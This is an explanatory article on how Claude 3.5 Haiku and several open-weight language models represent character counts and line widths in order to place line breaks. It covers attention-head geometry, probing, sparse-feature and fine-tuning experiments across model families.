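The heads in layer 1 also respond to token lengths, but they can read the estimate from layer 0 as well. Their individual outputs are already curved, and they seem to make the count sharper. To measure the improvement, the researchers took the count whose classifier vector best matched the heads' combined output and compared it with the true count. The five layer 0 heads reached an R² of 0.93, and eleven heads from the first two layers reached 0.97. (These scores are not directly comparable with the linear probe's 0.985, since the probe reads the full hidden state and makes its prediction in a different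 way.)

This account explains more than the plots of the curve do, because it derives a usable count from the model's weights and attention patterns without assuming that the finished curve has a particular shape. It is still a simplified description of average behaviour, and it leaves out the MLPs, whose contribution is smaller but not negligible.

### Characters that disturb the count

If the heads measure from the last line break, drawing their attention elsewhere should disrupt the measurement. To find something that would do this, Gurnee and colleagues checked what else the counting heads do in ordinary text. Some heads that usually attend from one line break to the previous one sometimes attended to the characters "@@" instead. In git diffs, a standard format for showing changes to code, "@@" marks off a header at the start of a line, and it may be useful to start counting after the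 header rather than at the line break.

The researchers then inserted "@@" into the aluminum prompt, where it has no such function, without changing the line lengths. The heads split their attention between the previous line break and the "@@", and the model no longer reliably predicted the next line break.

To see whether any odd pair of characters would do this, they tried 180 different pairs in the same places. Before the insertions, the model gave the line break a probability of 0.79. Most pairs lowered this moderately, and the line break usually remained the most likely next token. A few lowered it much more, and most of those were marks used in code or to separate pieces of text, such as ">>", "}}" and "||". The pairs that drew more attention away from the line breaks generally lowered the probability more.

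The effect also appeared when the researchers asked the model which of two lines was shorter. Inserting "@@" could change its answer, regardless of the order of the options. When the text after the "@@" was still longer than the other line, the model chose the other line, as expected if it measures length from the "@@".

The researchers predicted the effect of "@@" from what the heads do, rather than trying characters until one worked. The correlation across the 180 pairs is weaker support, because code-like symbols might also make a line break less likely for reasons unrelated to counting. It is also unclear which measurement the insertion disrupts. The attention pattern in question runs from one line break to the one before it, so the insertion may distort the measured length of the earlier lines rather than the count at "called".

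Gurnee and colleagues say they did not study, among other things, how the model handles uncertainty in its count, or text in which the characters on the page are not the ones that should count towards the width, such as a web link in Markdown or a footnote command in LaTeX. They also describe their work as showing that such structures exist, not as a general method for finding them. They could sort hidden states by the true character count and plot the averages because that count is easy to compute for any text. The same approach would be much harder for a more complex concept with no agreed scale.

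## How Claude 3.5 Haiku measures the space left and decides to break the line

Once Claude 3.5 Haiku has counted about 42 characters at "called", it still has to compare that count with the line width, which it gets from the earlier lines.

### A second curve at the line breaks

Gurnee and colleagues found that the hidden state at each line-break token contains the width, in characters, of the line that has just ended. A family of sparse features covers these widths in overlapping ranges, as other features do for the character count. The researchers' early searches failed partly because they had not expected the width to appear only at line breaks.

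Haiku seems to compute the line width much as it computes the character count, but partly with different attention heads. The counting heads attend by default to the last line break, and this method needs some adjustment when the current token is itself a line break.

To compare the two quantities, the researchers trained a classifier for the 150 possible widths, like the one they had trained for the 150 counts, which gave them a vector for each width and each count. In the residual stream, each count vector is most similar to the width vector for the same number, but their cosine similarity is at most about 0.25, where 1 would mean the same direction and 0 a right angle. The two curves therefore run in the same order but point mostly in different directions, which probably helps other components read one quantity without picking up the other. The model still has to compare the two, and a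 match between equal numbers would come too late to give warning, because the line is then already full.

The researchers used an attribution graph, a diagram of how sparse features raise or lower one another on a single prompt, to find the attention head that makes the comparison. In the graph for the aluminum prompt, several links ran from features at the previous line break to features that predict a new one, and these links led them to the head. The most important feature for the head's key represented a previous line of 40 to 60 characters, and the most important feature for its query represented a current count of 35 to 50 characters.

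### Rotating one curve onto the other

Such a head is a boundary head. One matrix, W_Q, produces its queries and another, W_K, its keys, so the score for a line break is

score = (W_Q · hidden state at "called") · (W_K · hidden state at the line break)

Training sets the two matrices, W_Q and W_K, which then stay the same for every text. Gurnee and colleagues multiplied the count vectors by W_Q and the width vectors by W_K, then measured the similarities again.

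| Where the vectors are compared | Which pairs match best | Highest similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | Count equal to width | About 0.25 |
| Boundary head | Count slightly below width | Close to 1 |
| Random head in the same layer | Almost no pattern | – |

In effect, the boundary head's matrices rotate one curve onto the other and shift it a little along its length, so the head attends to the line break when the count is slightly below the width. Because the same shift applies at every width, the model doesn't need a separate detector for lines of 50, 80 or 150 characters. The method also works with other separators, such as double line breaks or vertical bars, because separate parts of the head determine where it attends and what it copies.

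The random head is an important control because a matrix that mapped all its inputs onto a few directions could produce high similarities between almost any vectors. But such a matrix wouldn't match each count with a slightly larger width. A control with more heads would be stronger.

### How a dot product can measure a difference

The rotation is easiest to follow on a circle. Let *T* be the number of characters in a full turn, and place the count *i* at the angle 2π*i*/*T* and the width *k* at 2π*k*/*T*. W_K leaves the width where it is, while W_Q turns the count forward by *e* characters:

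query = (cos 2π(i + e)/T, sin 2π(i + e)/T)

key = (cos 2πk/T, sin 2πk/T)

Since cos A cos B + sin A sin B = cos(A − B), their dot product is

query · key = cos(2π(k − i − e)/T)

The score now depends on the count *i* and the width *k* only through their difference, *k* − *i*, which is the remaining distance. It is highest when exactly *e* characters remain. Rotary encoding uses the same identity to measure the distance between two tokens, but its designers chose the angles. Haiku learned its angles in training, and they represent numbers of characters.

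*Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* describes an ideal helix for the count in the same way, with *i*/*T* as a third coordinate. This would add a term proportional to *ik* to the dot product unless the head's matrices leave that coordinate out.

The next table compares the circle (*T* = 160, *e* = 5) with a one-dimensional code that stores each quantity as a plain number.

| Count | Width | Remaining distance | Score on the circle | Count × width |
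|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 40 | 0.20 | 500 |
| 42 | 50 | 8 | 0.99 | 2,100 |
| 45 | 50 | 5 | 1.00 | 2,250 |
| 50 | 50 | 0 | 0.98 | 2,500 |
| 50 | 150 | 100 | −0.83 | 7,500 |
| 145 | 150 | 5 | 1.00 | 21,750 |

The product in the last column has no such peak. It is more than three times as large for a line with 50 of 150 characters as for one with 45 of 50. Scaling or shifting the numbers first doesn't produce a peak at a fixed remaining distance either.

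The algebra requires the code to curve, but not necessarily into a circle. The expression −(*k* − *i* − *e*)² also peaks when *e* characters remain, and multiplying it out gives only products of *i*, *i*², *k* and *k*². A head could therefore compute it if the model stored every number together with its square, which would place the numbers along a parabola. However, the squares would run up to 22,500, so the vectors would differ greatly in length and layer normalisation would distort them.

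A single circle gives a broad peak. In the table, the score hardly changes between 8 and 5 characters remaining, so a little noise would hide the difference. Haiku's curves have more dimensions, and the extra waves narrow the peak. For the curve with one and five cycles from the previous section, the score at a distance of 8 would be 0.91 instead of 0.99.

The extra waves also bring back the ripples. On the same curve, the score climbs again to 0.65 when 37 characters remain, which is 32 away from the peak. Gurnee and colleagues see such ripples in the boundary heads too, and they note that softmax, the last step of attention, limits their effect because it exponentiates the scores before turning them into weights. If the head first multiplies the similarities by 10, a line break's weight relative to the other tokens is e^(10 − 6.5), or about 33, times as large at the peak as at the ripple.

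### Several heads with different offsets

Haiku has several boundary heads, and each rotates the curves by a different amount. They usually come in sets of about three, and several layers have such a set, with similar offsets. In one comparison of three heads, the first matched counts with equal widths, the second with larger widths, and the third with smaller ones. Even the third kind can be useful, because on the circle its score keeps rising until the line is full.

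One head would not be enough because its response rises and then falls. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of head 0, whose output is similar when 5 characters remain and when 17 remain. An offset of 11 on the circle would produce this, since 5 and 17 are equally far from 11. The difference would matter for "aluminum", which fits in 17 characters but not in 5.

The researchers also trained classifiers for remaining distances below 40 and used them to measure how each head's output changes as the line fills.

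| Boundary head | Remaining distances over which its output changes most |
|---|---|
| Head 0 | 0–10 and 15–20 |
| Head 1 | 10–20 |
| Head 2 | 5–15 |

Head 0's output changes little between 10 and 15 characters, as expected near a peak, but the other two heads distinguish counts in that range. Suppose head 0's output has length 0.6 at both 5 and 17 characters, while head 1's has length 0.1 at 5 and 0.8 at 17. If the two outputs point in different directions, their sum is at (0.6, 0.1) for 5 characters and (0.6, 0.8) for 17, so later layers can tell the two counts apart.

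As with the first counting heads, each boundary head's output stays close to a straight line. A head can only take a weighted sum of its inputs and multiply it by a fixed matrix, so it can't add much curvature. The boundary heads' outputs add up to a curve with the remaining distances spaced evenly along it. Two dimensions capture 92 per cent of the variance. The character count needed six dimensions, but it has to cover a much larger range of 150 values.

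After finding the first boundary head, the researchers predicted that others must exist to supply the curvature, and they found them. Because the prediction could have failed, its success is better evidence than a description of heads they already knew about. On real text, each head's attention to the line break peaked at a different remaining distance, which agreed with the analysis of the heads' matrices. *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen, 2026) describes three heads in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct that make a similar comparison.

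### Changing the remaining distance

Gurnee and colleagues tested the two-dimensional curve as they had tested the character count, by removing its two dimensions from the hidden states. This greatly increased the model's loss where the next token was a line break and had little effect elsewhere.

They then patched other remaining distances into the last token of the aluminum prompt, which raised or lowered the probability of a line break. The completion in this test was "aluminum" with a full stop, which takes ten characters including the space. The word should therefore become more likely than a line break once the substituted distance reaches ten.

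The earlier patching experiment changed the count, one of the inputs to the comparison, while this one changes the result, the remaining distance. Replacing it here would have little effect if later layers recomputed it from the count and the width. Together, the two experiments are good evidence that the model uses the quantities in the proposed order.

The evidence for the rotation comes from the heads' matrices and attention patterns, and neither experiment changes the rotation itself. A more direct test would rotate the boundary heads' queries by a few more characters and check whether the line break moves by the same amount.

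### Whether the next word fits

The boundary heads activate a family of sparse features about a third of the way through the model. Each feature responds to a certain range of remaining distances, whatever the next word is. (Mammals have comparable brain cells, called boundary cells, which fire at particular distances from a wall.) Later layers then factor in the length of the next word.

In the attribution graph for the aluminum prompt, the most influential feature is a late one that is active when the next word would overrun the line. Its two main inputs are a feature that promotes the word "aluminum" and one of the features that represent the remaining distance. The late feature makes a line break more likely and "aluminum" less likely. Haiku must therefore compute a candidate for the next word before it selects between that word and a line break. Other late features are active when the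 next word only just fits, and they make a line break less likely.

To see how the model combines the remaining distance with the length of the next token, Gurnee and colleagues took hidden states from about 90 per cent of the way through the model. They averaged these states for each remaining distance from 1 to 15, and separately for each token length from 1 to 15. The two sets of averages lie in nearly perpendicular subspaces, and each set is only moderately curved.

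If the representations of the remaining distance *i* and the next word's length *j*, including its space, were perfectly straight, they could be drawn as the horizontal and vertical axes of a graph. With 8 characters left, "tin" would be at (8, 4) and "aluminum" at (8, 9). A word fits if *j* is no larger than *i*, so the diagonal separates the words that fit from those that don't. (Gurnee and colleagues give *i* − *j* ≥ 0 as the condition for a line break, but by their own definitions it is the condition for the word to fit.) A later component only has to compute *i* − *j*, which is a weighted sum.

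This would fail if both quantities increased along the same direction. The hidden state would then contain only their sum, and a word of 9 characters with 8 remaining would look the same as a word of 8 with 9 remaining. The directions don't have to be exactly perpendicular, but if they were only 20 degrees apart, the weights would have to be about four times as large as at a right angle to give the same difference, and they would amplify noise by the same factor.

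The real averages are slightly curved, so the researchers worked in three dimensions. They added the average for each remaining distance to the average for each token length, and found a plane that separates the sums correctly. But these sums are artificial, and such a plane almost always exists when the two sets of averages are nearly straight and perpendicular. As a more informative test, they applied the same plane to hidden states from real text, where it predicted line breaks with an AUC of 0.91, meaning that it correctly ranks a random token that a line break should follow against a random token that it should not 91 per cent of the time.

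Some of the errors arise because the plane uses only three dimensions, and others because the researchers labelled each token with the word that actually came next, whereas the model can only use its prediction of that word. Haiku itself may therefore do better than this score suggests.

### One likely word or all of them

An ideal predictor would consider every possible next word. Suppose that, with no line limit, it gave "aluminum" a probability of 0.7, other words too long for the remaining space 0.1 in total, and words that fit 0.2. At the end of the line, it should move the combined 0.8 from the words that are too long to the line break and leave the words that fit at 0.2.

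Haiku doesn't seem to do this. Gurnee and colleagues compared its predictions at the end of a line with its predictions for the same text without line breaks, and the word probabilities were quite different. The comparison is not perfectly clean, since removing the line breaks also changes what kind of document the text appears to be. But it suggests the model relies mainly on the length of its most likely next word.

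There are signs that the model partly uses the ideal method. Some of the late features that promote or suppress a line break also make long tokens less likely in general. This helps if the model predicts the wrong next word, because any word that does appear on the line has to be short enough to fit.

The remaining distance is also useful after a line break. If a line of width 50 ends at character 42, the next word must have at least eight letters, or it would have fitted on the line. The word could therefore be "aluminum" but not "tin". Haiku has features that respond to how much room was left on the line that just ended, which would help it predict the first word of the next line.

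### What remains unexplained

It is unclear how Haiku gets a single width from several earlier lines. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that it might use the longest line so far, or an average that gives more weight to recent lines. The two complete lines of the aluminum prompt have 49 and 47 characters, so the first method gives a width of 49 and the second gives 48 or a little less. Both give the right answer for "tin" and "aluminum". A six-letter word would bring the last line to exactly 49 characters, which fits only under the first method, so such prompts might show which method the model uses.

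The model may also use several line widths rather than compute a single one. A boundary head can attend to several line breaks at once, each with its own key. With a count of 42 and an offset of 5, the line of 47 characters would match best and the line of 49 slightly less well. The head would then combine the widths through its attention weights.

At least one open model places line breaks more accurately when it has more earlier lines to go by. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* reports that Llama-3.1-8B misses the right place for a line break by 13.5 characters on average, but by 32.9 when it has only one to three earlier lines. The model may combine evidence from several lines, or it may use only the latest line but need a few examples before it treats the text as wrapped.

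Words made of several tokens are another difficulty. If the vocabulary split "aluminum" into two equal pieces, the first would need only 5 characters with its space and would seem to fit in the remaining 8. The model has to break the line before the first piece, so it needs the length of the whole word. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the separating plane can't fully explain how the model handles these words. Haiku's vocabulary includes a zero-width token that marks the following letter as a capital. The features that predict a line break sometimes respond to this token when the word after it is too long, which suggests that Haiku looks further ahead than the next token.

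Finally, the account doesn't explain how the model handles error in its early estimate of the character count. Gurnee and colleagues interpret a hidden state's position along the count curve as the model's estimate, and the length of its projection into the six dimensions as the model's confidence. If that is right, an uncertain count would produce a shorter query and less extreme attention scores in the boundary heads. The uncertainty could then carry over into the estimate of the remaining distance, but they have not tested whether it does.

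## Character counting compared across open models

Claude 3.5 Haiku is a closed model, so researchers outside Anthropic can't inspect its hidden states. They can inspect those of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, to check whether other models count characters in a similar way. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, a research post by Sinii and Balagansky (2026) of T-Tech, does this for five families of models: GPT-2, Pythia, Llama, Gemma and Qwen.

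### One test for every model

Sinii and Balagansky took 1,000 documents from FineWeb, a public collection of web text, choosing ones that had no line breaks and were long enough to fill at least ten lines. They wrapped each document at 150 characters and labelled each token with the number of characters since the last line break.

Some models have a separate token for a line break, while others also have tokens that combine a line break with spaces or other characters. Sinii and Balagansky therefore counted any token whose text contains a line break as a line break. To score a model, they checked whether its most likely next token contained a line break at each point where the wrapped text has one.

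This score ignores false alarms, so a model that predicted a line break after every word would get 100 per cent. A model that counted perfectly would get less, because it would miss some breaks by predicting the wrong next word. The scores are therefore more useful for comparing models than for measuring how well any one of them counts.

GPT-2 models scored between 12.3 and 19.7 per cent. Pythia-160m scored 36.1 per cent and Pythia-410m 63.8 per cent, and a larger Pythia model scored only slightly higher. The Gemma 2 models scored between 71.1 and 78.1 per cent, and the Gemma 3 models between 63.9 and 75.1. The smallest Qwen3 model scored 39.0 per cent, and the others between 60.7 and 67.8.

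### Why GPT-2 falls behind

Larger models clearly do better within the Pythia and Qwen families, but size can't explain the differences between families. GPT-2-XL, with about 1.5 billion parameters, placed 19.7 per cent of the breaks correctly, compared with 63.8 per cent for Pythia-410m. Even Pythia-160m did nearly twice as well as GPT-2-XL, which is about ten times its size.

Sinii and Balagansky suspect that the models differ because their training data contained different amounts of wrapped text. This is plausible, since GPT-2 was trained on web pages that Reddit users had linked to, where a line break usually ends a paragraph. Pythia was trained on the Pile, a mixed collection that includes source code, emails, court opinions and old books. Gurnee and colleagues list several of these document types as sources of text with fixed line widths.

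But the two families also encode position differently: GPT-2 has a table of position vectors, while Pythia uses rotary encoding. Their vocabularies and the amount of text they were trained on differ too. Any of these differences could contribute to the gap.

A direct test would be to train two copies of one model on the same documents, keeping the wrapped lines for one copy and joining them back into paragraphs for the other. If exposure to wrapped text is the cause, only the copy trained on wrapped text should learn to place line breaks well. The models could be small, since 410 million parameters are evidently enough. An easier check would be to test CodeParrot, the version of GPT-2 trained on Python code. If it wrapped text well, GPT-2's architecture could not be the obstacle. A failure would be harder to interpret, because code and wrapped prose break lines for different reasons. Sinii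 and Balagansky report neither experiment.

### Where the count is easiest to read

For seven of the models, Sinii and Balagansky trained a linear probe on each layer to predict the character count. At the layer with the highest R², they averaged the hidden states for each count and applied PCA to the averages.

| Model | Newline accuracy | Best layer | Probe R² | Variance of the averages in three components |
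|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 77.9% | 11 | 0.868 | 93.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5% | 5 | 0.852 | 95.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Not reported | 5 | 0.791 | 97.1% |
| Pythia-160m | 36.1% | 3 | 0.744 | 95.4% |
| Pythia-410m | 63.8% | 6 | 0.724 | 97.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 63.9–75.1% (whole family) | 18 | 0.491 | 98.2% |
| GPT-2 | 12.3–19.7% (whole family) | 6 | 0.363 | 78.8% |

All of these R² values are well below Haiku's 0.985. If the counts are spread evenly over 150 characters, the typical error is about 5 characters for Haiku, 16 for Gemma-2-9B and 20 for Llama-3.1-8B. Gemma-2-9B still places more than three quarters of the breaks correctly, so it probably has a more precise count than a linear probe can recover.

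In the two Pythia models, the probe score is a poor guide to behaviour. The character count is slightly easier to read from Pythia-160m than from Pythia-410m, yet the larger model places far more line breaks correctly. It must be better at another part of the task, such as estimating the line width, comparing it with the count or predicting the next word.

The best layer ranges from 3 to 18 across the open models, whereas Haiku's character count can be read with high accuracy after its second layer. Part of this spread comes from the models' different depths. Layer 3 of 12 in Pythia-160m and layer 11 of 42 in Gemma-2-9B are both about a quarter of the way through. The best layer comes even earlier, relative to depth, in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. Only GPT-2 and Gemma-3-4B, which have the lowest scores, peak about halfway through.

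The test text may also contribute to the later peaks. Every line had the same width, so the probe can't separate the character count from the remaining distance. Haiku computes the remaining distance after the count. If the open models do too, the probe may work best at a layer that contains both quantities, rather than at the layer where the model finishes counting.

### The odd case of Gemma-3-4B

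Gemma-3-4B has a probe R² of only 0.49, although the Gemma 3 family predicts line breaks well. Sinii and Balagansky don't report this model's accuracy separately, but the lowest score they report for the family is 63.9 per cent. The averages for Gemma-3-4B also lie closer to a three-dimensional space than those of any other model in the table.

The linear probe may simply be the wrong tool. Suppose a model placed the 150 counts at even steps around a full circle, with no noise at all. The start and end of the line would then be neighbours on the circle, and a linear probe would have to give them nearly the same value. Its R² could not exceed 6/π², or about 0.61, even though every count had its own point. (On the half circle in the first section, the ends are far apart, which is why the probe did so well there.)

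The model may also keep a precise count only where the count is useful. A line break can't be close when 100 characters remain, so distinguishing count 40 from count 50 helps little. If a model recorded the exact count over the last 30 characters of each line and gave all earlier tokens the same value, the best possible R² would be about 0.49. The match with Gemma-3-4B's score is a coincidence, but the example shows that a low score over the whole line is compatible with good line breaking.

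A third possibility is noise. The probe works on single tokens, which may lie far from the clean curve their averages form.

A classifier like the one Gurnee and colleagues trained for Haiku's 150 counts could detect a count represented on a closed circle. Measuring the probe's error separately for each part of the line would show whether the count becomes more precise near the end. If neither test found a precise count, noise or a quite different method of line breaking would become a more likely explanation.

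### Three dimensions or six

In the six models other than GPT-2, three principal components account for 94 to 98 per cent of the variance of the averages. Plotted along those components, the averages form a smooth curve in order of count, often a clear helix. GPT-2's curve is less coherent. An ordered curve in a few dimensions is the main feature the model families share.

The number of dimensions differs between models. Haiku needed six components to reach 95 per cent, whereas in Llama-3.1-8B the fourth to sixth components together add less than one percentage point. Gemma-2-9B is in between, with a fourth component that raises the total from 93.9 to 97.6 per cent. If this difference is real, it could affect how well the models break lines, because a curve with fewer waves allows a less precise comparison of count and width.

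However, the methods could have produced some of the difference. Sinii and Balagansky chose the layer where a linear probe works best, which favours layers in which the curve is relatively straight, and a straighter curve needs fewer dimensions. Haiku's test text mixed line widths, which could have had the opposite effect. A count of 140 occurs only on very wide lines, while a count of 10 occurs on lines of every width, so any information about line width in the hidden states would change the averages along the curve and might add dimensions. Running both analyses on the same text, at comparable layers, would remove these two explanations.

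### Clockwise and counterclockwise

The web version of the post, T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026), also includes measurements of how the curves turn. If *x* and *y* are the coordinates of the average for count *p* along the first two principal components, its angle is

θ(p) = atan2(y, x)

From one count to the next, this angle increases by an average of 1.94 degrees in Llama-3.1-8B and 1.90 degrees in Qwen3-8B, so their curves turn counterclockwise. It decreases by an average of 1.76 degrees in Gemma-2-9B and 1.82 degrees in GPT-2, so their curves turn clockwise. T-Tech concludes that the direction of the helix depends on the model.

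The direction of the turn has no meaning, because the sign of a principal component is arbitrary. If a vector *v* captures the most variance, −*v* captures exactly as much, and the software returns one or the other. Reversing the second component negates every *y*, which mirrors the plot and changes +1.94 to −1.94. Two programs could therefore give opposite directions for the same hidden states. The size of the turn doesn't depend on this choice and is more informative.

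### A period of about 155 characters

T-Tech also fitted a straight line to the angle:

θ(p) = ωp + b, with period T = 2π/|ω|

The period *T* is the number of characters the curve would need for a full turn at the fitted speed. The post gives *T* in tokens, but *p* counts characters. For the three stronger models, *T* is about 155, close to the line width of 150 characters, which might suggest that these models track position with a cycle matched to the line width.

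There is a simpler explanation. PCA tends to find sine and cosine waves in any smooth curve, as an earlier section explained for Haiku. Consider the random walk that Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein studied. If *t* runs from 0 at the start of the walk to 1 at the end, its path along the first two components is, up to scale,

(cos πt, ½ cos 2πt)

This U-shaped arc has no period because its ends never meet. However, it turns through 233 degrees around its average point, so T-Tech's fit would give it a "period" of about 183 for a walk of 150 steps. The total turn in the table is the average change in angle multiplied by 149 steps.

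| Curve | Steps in the main direction | Total turn | Fitted period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.2% | About 289° | 154.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 97.7% | About 283° | 154.2 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 80.0% | About 262° | 155.1 |
| GPT-2 | 57.7% | About 271° | 177.1 |
| Ideal random walk | 100% | 233° | About 183 |

None of the models' curves completes a full turn over the line. Llama-3.1-8B's curve turns 289 degrees in 149 steps, which at constant speed would give a period of about 186 characters. The fitted period is 155 because the fit gives more weight to the middle of the line, where the curve evidently turns faster than at the ends. The random-walk arc has the same imbalance, but an evenly spaced circle would not. The stronger models' curves turn further than a random walk's, but PCA would give a fitted period of roughly 150 for many smooth curves measured over 150 characters.

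Refitting the curve at other line widths, especially wider ones, would help decide between the two explanations. With lines of 300 characters, a clock with a fixed period of 155 would go around almost twice, and the fit should again give about 155. If the period only reflects the range of counts, the curve should go around about once, and the fitted period should rise to roughly 300. Shorter lines would be harder to interpret because PCA measures the angle from the points' average. Half a circle turns through 180 degrees around its true centre but about 245 degrees around its own average, so the fitted period would shrink even if the model's clock had not changed.

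If the period grew with the line width, the model might be representing the fraction of the line completed rather than the number of characters. Researchers could test this by projecting the averages for 80-character lines onto the components found for 150-character lines. Count 40 on the shorter lines should fall near count 40 on the longer ones if the model represents characters, and near count 75 if it represents the fraction. T-Tech reports the fit only for 150-character lines, and nobody appears to have published a refit at other widths.

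### Do matching sparse features add evidence?

Sinii and Balagansky also used public sparse autoencoders for Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and GPT-2 to look for features that track the count. They averaged each feature's activity at each count and ranked the features by how much this average varied along the line. Many of the top features are active over one stretch of the line, as in Haiku. For example, one in Llama-3.1-8B peaks near character 62, and one in Gemma-2-9B near 69. In each model, the peaks of the top 20 features are spread across almost the whole line. Automatically generated descriptions of these features often left out their connection with position.

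They then projected the averages onto the space spanned by the selected features. For Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, the projected curve nearly coincided with the original along the first five components, while GPT-2 showed larger gaps. The features' directions therefore contain most of the curve. This result is weaker than the one for Haiku, where Gurnee and colleagues rebuilt the curve from how active the features were on each token.

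Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, give a reason to be careful with such matches. They distinguish several ways in which an autoencoder can represent a curved structure:

- In capture, a small, fixed group of features reconstructs every point. The group has no more features than the structure has dimensions.
- In shattering, each feature covers its own part of the structure, with almost no overlap.
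- In dilution, many features overlap, and no small group is enough.

Bhalla and colleagues trained five types of sparse autoencoder on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B and tested them on concepts such as years, days of the week and colours. For each concept, they added features one at a time, always choosing the one that explained the most remaining variance. The explained variance kept rising well after the number of features passed the number of dimensions the concept occupied, so they classified the result as dilution. Individual features still covered limited regions. When tested on years, most autoencoders had features for the decade and features for the last digit, which were active every ten years.

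They also built artificial data from known shapes, including circles, helices and Möbius strips. The result depended on how many features the autoencoder could activate at once, which the researcher decides. The autoencoder came closest to capture with about four, shattered the shapes with fewer, and diluted them with more.

A sparse autoencoder tends to split a smooth curve into features that each cover a stretch of the line of text, so finding such features in Llama, Gemma and GPT-2 adds little to the finding that all three have such a curve. GPT-2's position features are less regular, and it places few line breaks correctly.

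A mismatch between features would also be hard to interpret. Bhalla and colleagues argue that a curve can be divided in many equally good ways, so two autoencoders may divide it differently even within the same model. This didn't happen with Haiku's character count, where crosscoders of three sizes found similar ranges. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the start of the line anchors the first ranges. Bhalla and colleagues did not test character counts, so it is unclear how far their results apply here. The curve itself is still a safer basis for comparing models than a list of features.

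### The missing comparison between count and width

These measurements do not show that the open models use the curve to break lines. Sinii and Balagansky call the probe results correlational, and they did not alter any hidden states, although other researchers have done so in Llama-3.1-8B. They also did not test for boundary heads. Their text had only one line width, so they could not have seen a head match each count with a slightly larger width, which was the main evidence for such heads in Haiku.

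Gurnee and colleagues published one attribution graph each for Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 4B, using the opening of the Gettysburg Address wrapped at a fixed width, but did not analyse the graphs in their paper. The link to each graph highlights one feature labelled as indicating that the end of the line is near. This feature is in layer 14 of 26 in Gemma 2 2B and layer 30 of 36 in Qwen3 4B. Haiku's features for the remaining distance appear about a third of the way through the model, so the highlighted features may correspond to Haiku's later features, which also take the next word into account.

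A feature tracks remaining distance only if it responds at the same remaining distance on lines of many widths, whatever their character count, and a label and a single prompt can't show this. Attribution graphs also take the attention patterns as given, so they don't explain why a head attends to an earlier line break. To find out whether these models rotate the curve for character count onto the curve for line width, researchers would have to examine the heads' query and key matrices, as Gurnee and colleagues did for Haiku.

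## Tests of whether the helix does any work

In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Eric Todd, Tal Haklay and colleagues report experiments that change the curve for the character count in Llama-3.1-8B. They removed the curve from the hidden states, trained the model to make it more regular, and copied the more regular version back into the original model. Removing the curve tests whether the model uses the dimensions that contain it. The other experiments help with the harder question of whether the curve has to be a helix or whether any orderly record of the count would do.

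### Removing the curve

The linear probe for the character count works best at layer 5, with an R² of 0.86. T-Tech also found layer 5 best in this model. The average hidden states again form a helix-like curve along their first three principal components, which account for 96.8 per cent of the variance.

To measure behaviour, the researchers wrapped 300 web documents at widths of up to 300 characters. They recorded how far short of the line width the model first predicted a line break, allowing for the length of the next word. Only early breaks count as errors, the reverse of Sinii and Balagansky's accuracy score, which ignored false alarms.

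Removing the three components at layer 5 raised the average error on 150-character lines from 7.6 characters to 22.5, and the error increased more on wider lines. Removing three random directions had no effect. The model evidently uses these components to break lines, as Claude 3.5 Haiku does. *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* gives evidence from patching other ordered quantities that similar curves play a causal role in Gemma and Qwen models.

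However, like the experiments on Haiku, this doesn't show what shape the counts form, because removing the three dimensions would do just as much harm if the counts lay along a zigzag in them.

### Training the model towards an ideal helix

If the model uses the helix to wrap text, making the helix cleaner should improve its wrapping. To test this, Todd and colleagues trained a low-rank adapter (LoRA), which adds a small trainable correction to frozen weights. The adapter had rank 1, the smallest possible, and changed the attention and MLP weights of layers 0 to 5.

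They first trained three linear probes on the original model, one for the count *v* itself and two for its cosine and sine with a period of 155 characters. Together, the three readings give each token a position in three dimensions. The target for count *v* is a point on the ideal helix

(cos 2πv/155, sin 2πv/155, v/155)

after the researchers have rotated the helix to match the model's own curve and made it 1.2 times as large. They chose the period with the same fit that T-Tech used, so the helix makes just under one turn over 150 characters.

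The loss has two terms:

L = L_mean + λ L_spread

L_mean = average over v of ‖m_v − t_v‖² / r₀²

L_spread = (σ/σ₀ − τ)²

Here *m_v* is the average position of tokens with count *v*, and *t_v* is their target. Dividing by r₀², the average squared distance of the original averages from their centre, puts the first term on a standard scale. That term falls to zero when every average reaches its target. In the second term, σ is the typical distance of single tokens from the average for their count, and σ₀ is the same distance in the original model. With τ set to 0.5 and λ to 1, this term starts at 0.25 and falls to zero when σ is half of σ₀.

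The loss does not depend on which token the model predicts next. For comparison, the researchers trained a second adapter in the ordinary way, to predict the next token of wrapped text. Both adapters had the same size and location and learned from the same 1,600 documents, wrapped at random widths from 20 to 150.

| Model | Mean error in characters | Fit to the helix, counts 20–150 | Fit to the helix, counts 20–300 |
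|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 13.5 | 0.69 | 0.18 |
| Trained towards the helix | 7.3 | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| Trained on the text | 4.6 | 0.73 | 0.19 |

The fit is the share of the variance in the tokens' positions that the ideal helix explains. Training towards the helix, without ever correcting the output, gave about 70 per cent of the improvement that ordinary training did. It helped at 95 per cent of the tested combinations of line width and number of earlier lines.

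The helix-trained model breaks lines early more often than the original does, but much closer to the edge. Many of the original's early breaks fall short of the edge by 40 to 100 characters or more. The helix-trained model's lower error therefore can't be due only to breaking lines less often, which would also reduce the error because the measure counts only early breaks.

Ordinary training keeps most of its advantage when the text has only one to three earlier lines. With five or more, the two trained models differ by about 0.4 characters. A model has to infer from the first few lines that a text is wrapped and how wide its lines are, and a better count doesn't supply that information.

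The result is good evidence that the count affects line breaking, but the last row of the table casts some doubt on the helix's role. The model that is best at wrapping text fits the ideal helix hardly any better than the original model does, so a model can get much better at wrapping text without a more regular helix.

The helix training also lowered the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, from 65.4 to 62.5 per cent, and its score on the GSM8K maths problems from 52.5 to 49.8. The ordinary adapter left both scores nearly unchanged. The difference is probably because the ordinary adapter's loss penalises anything that makes the next token harder to predict, whereas the helix loss covers only three coordinates.

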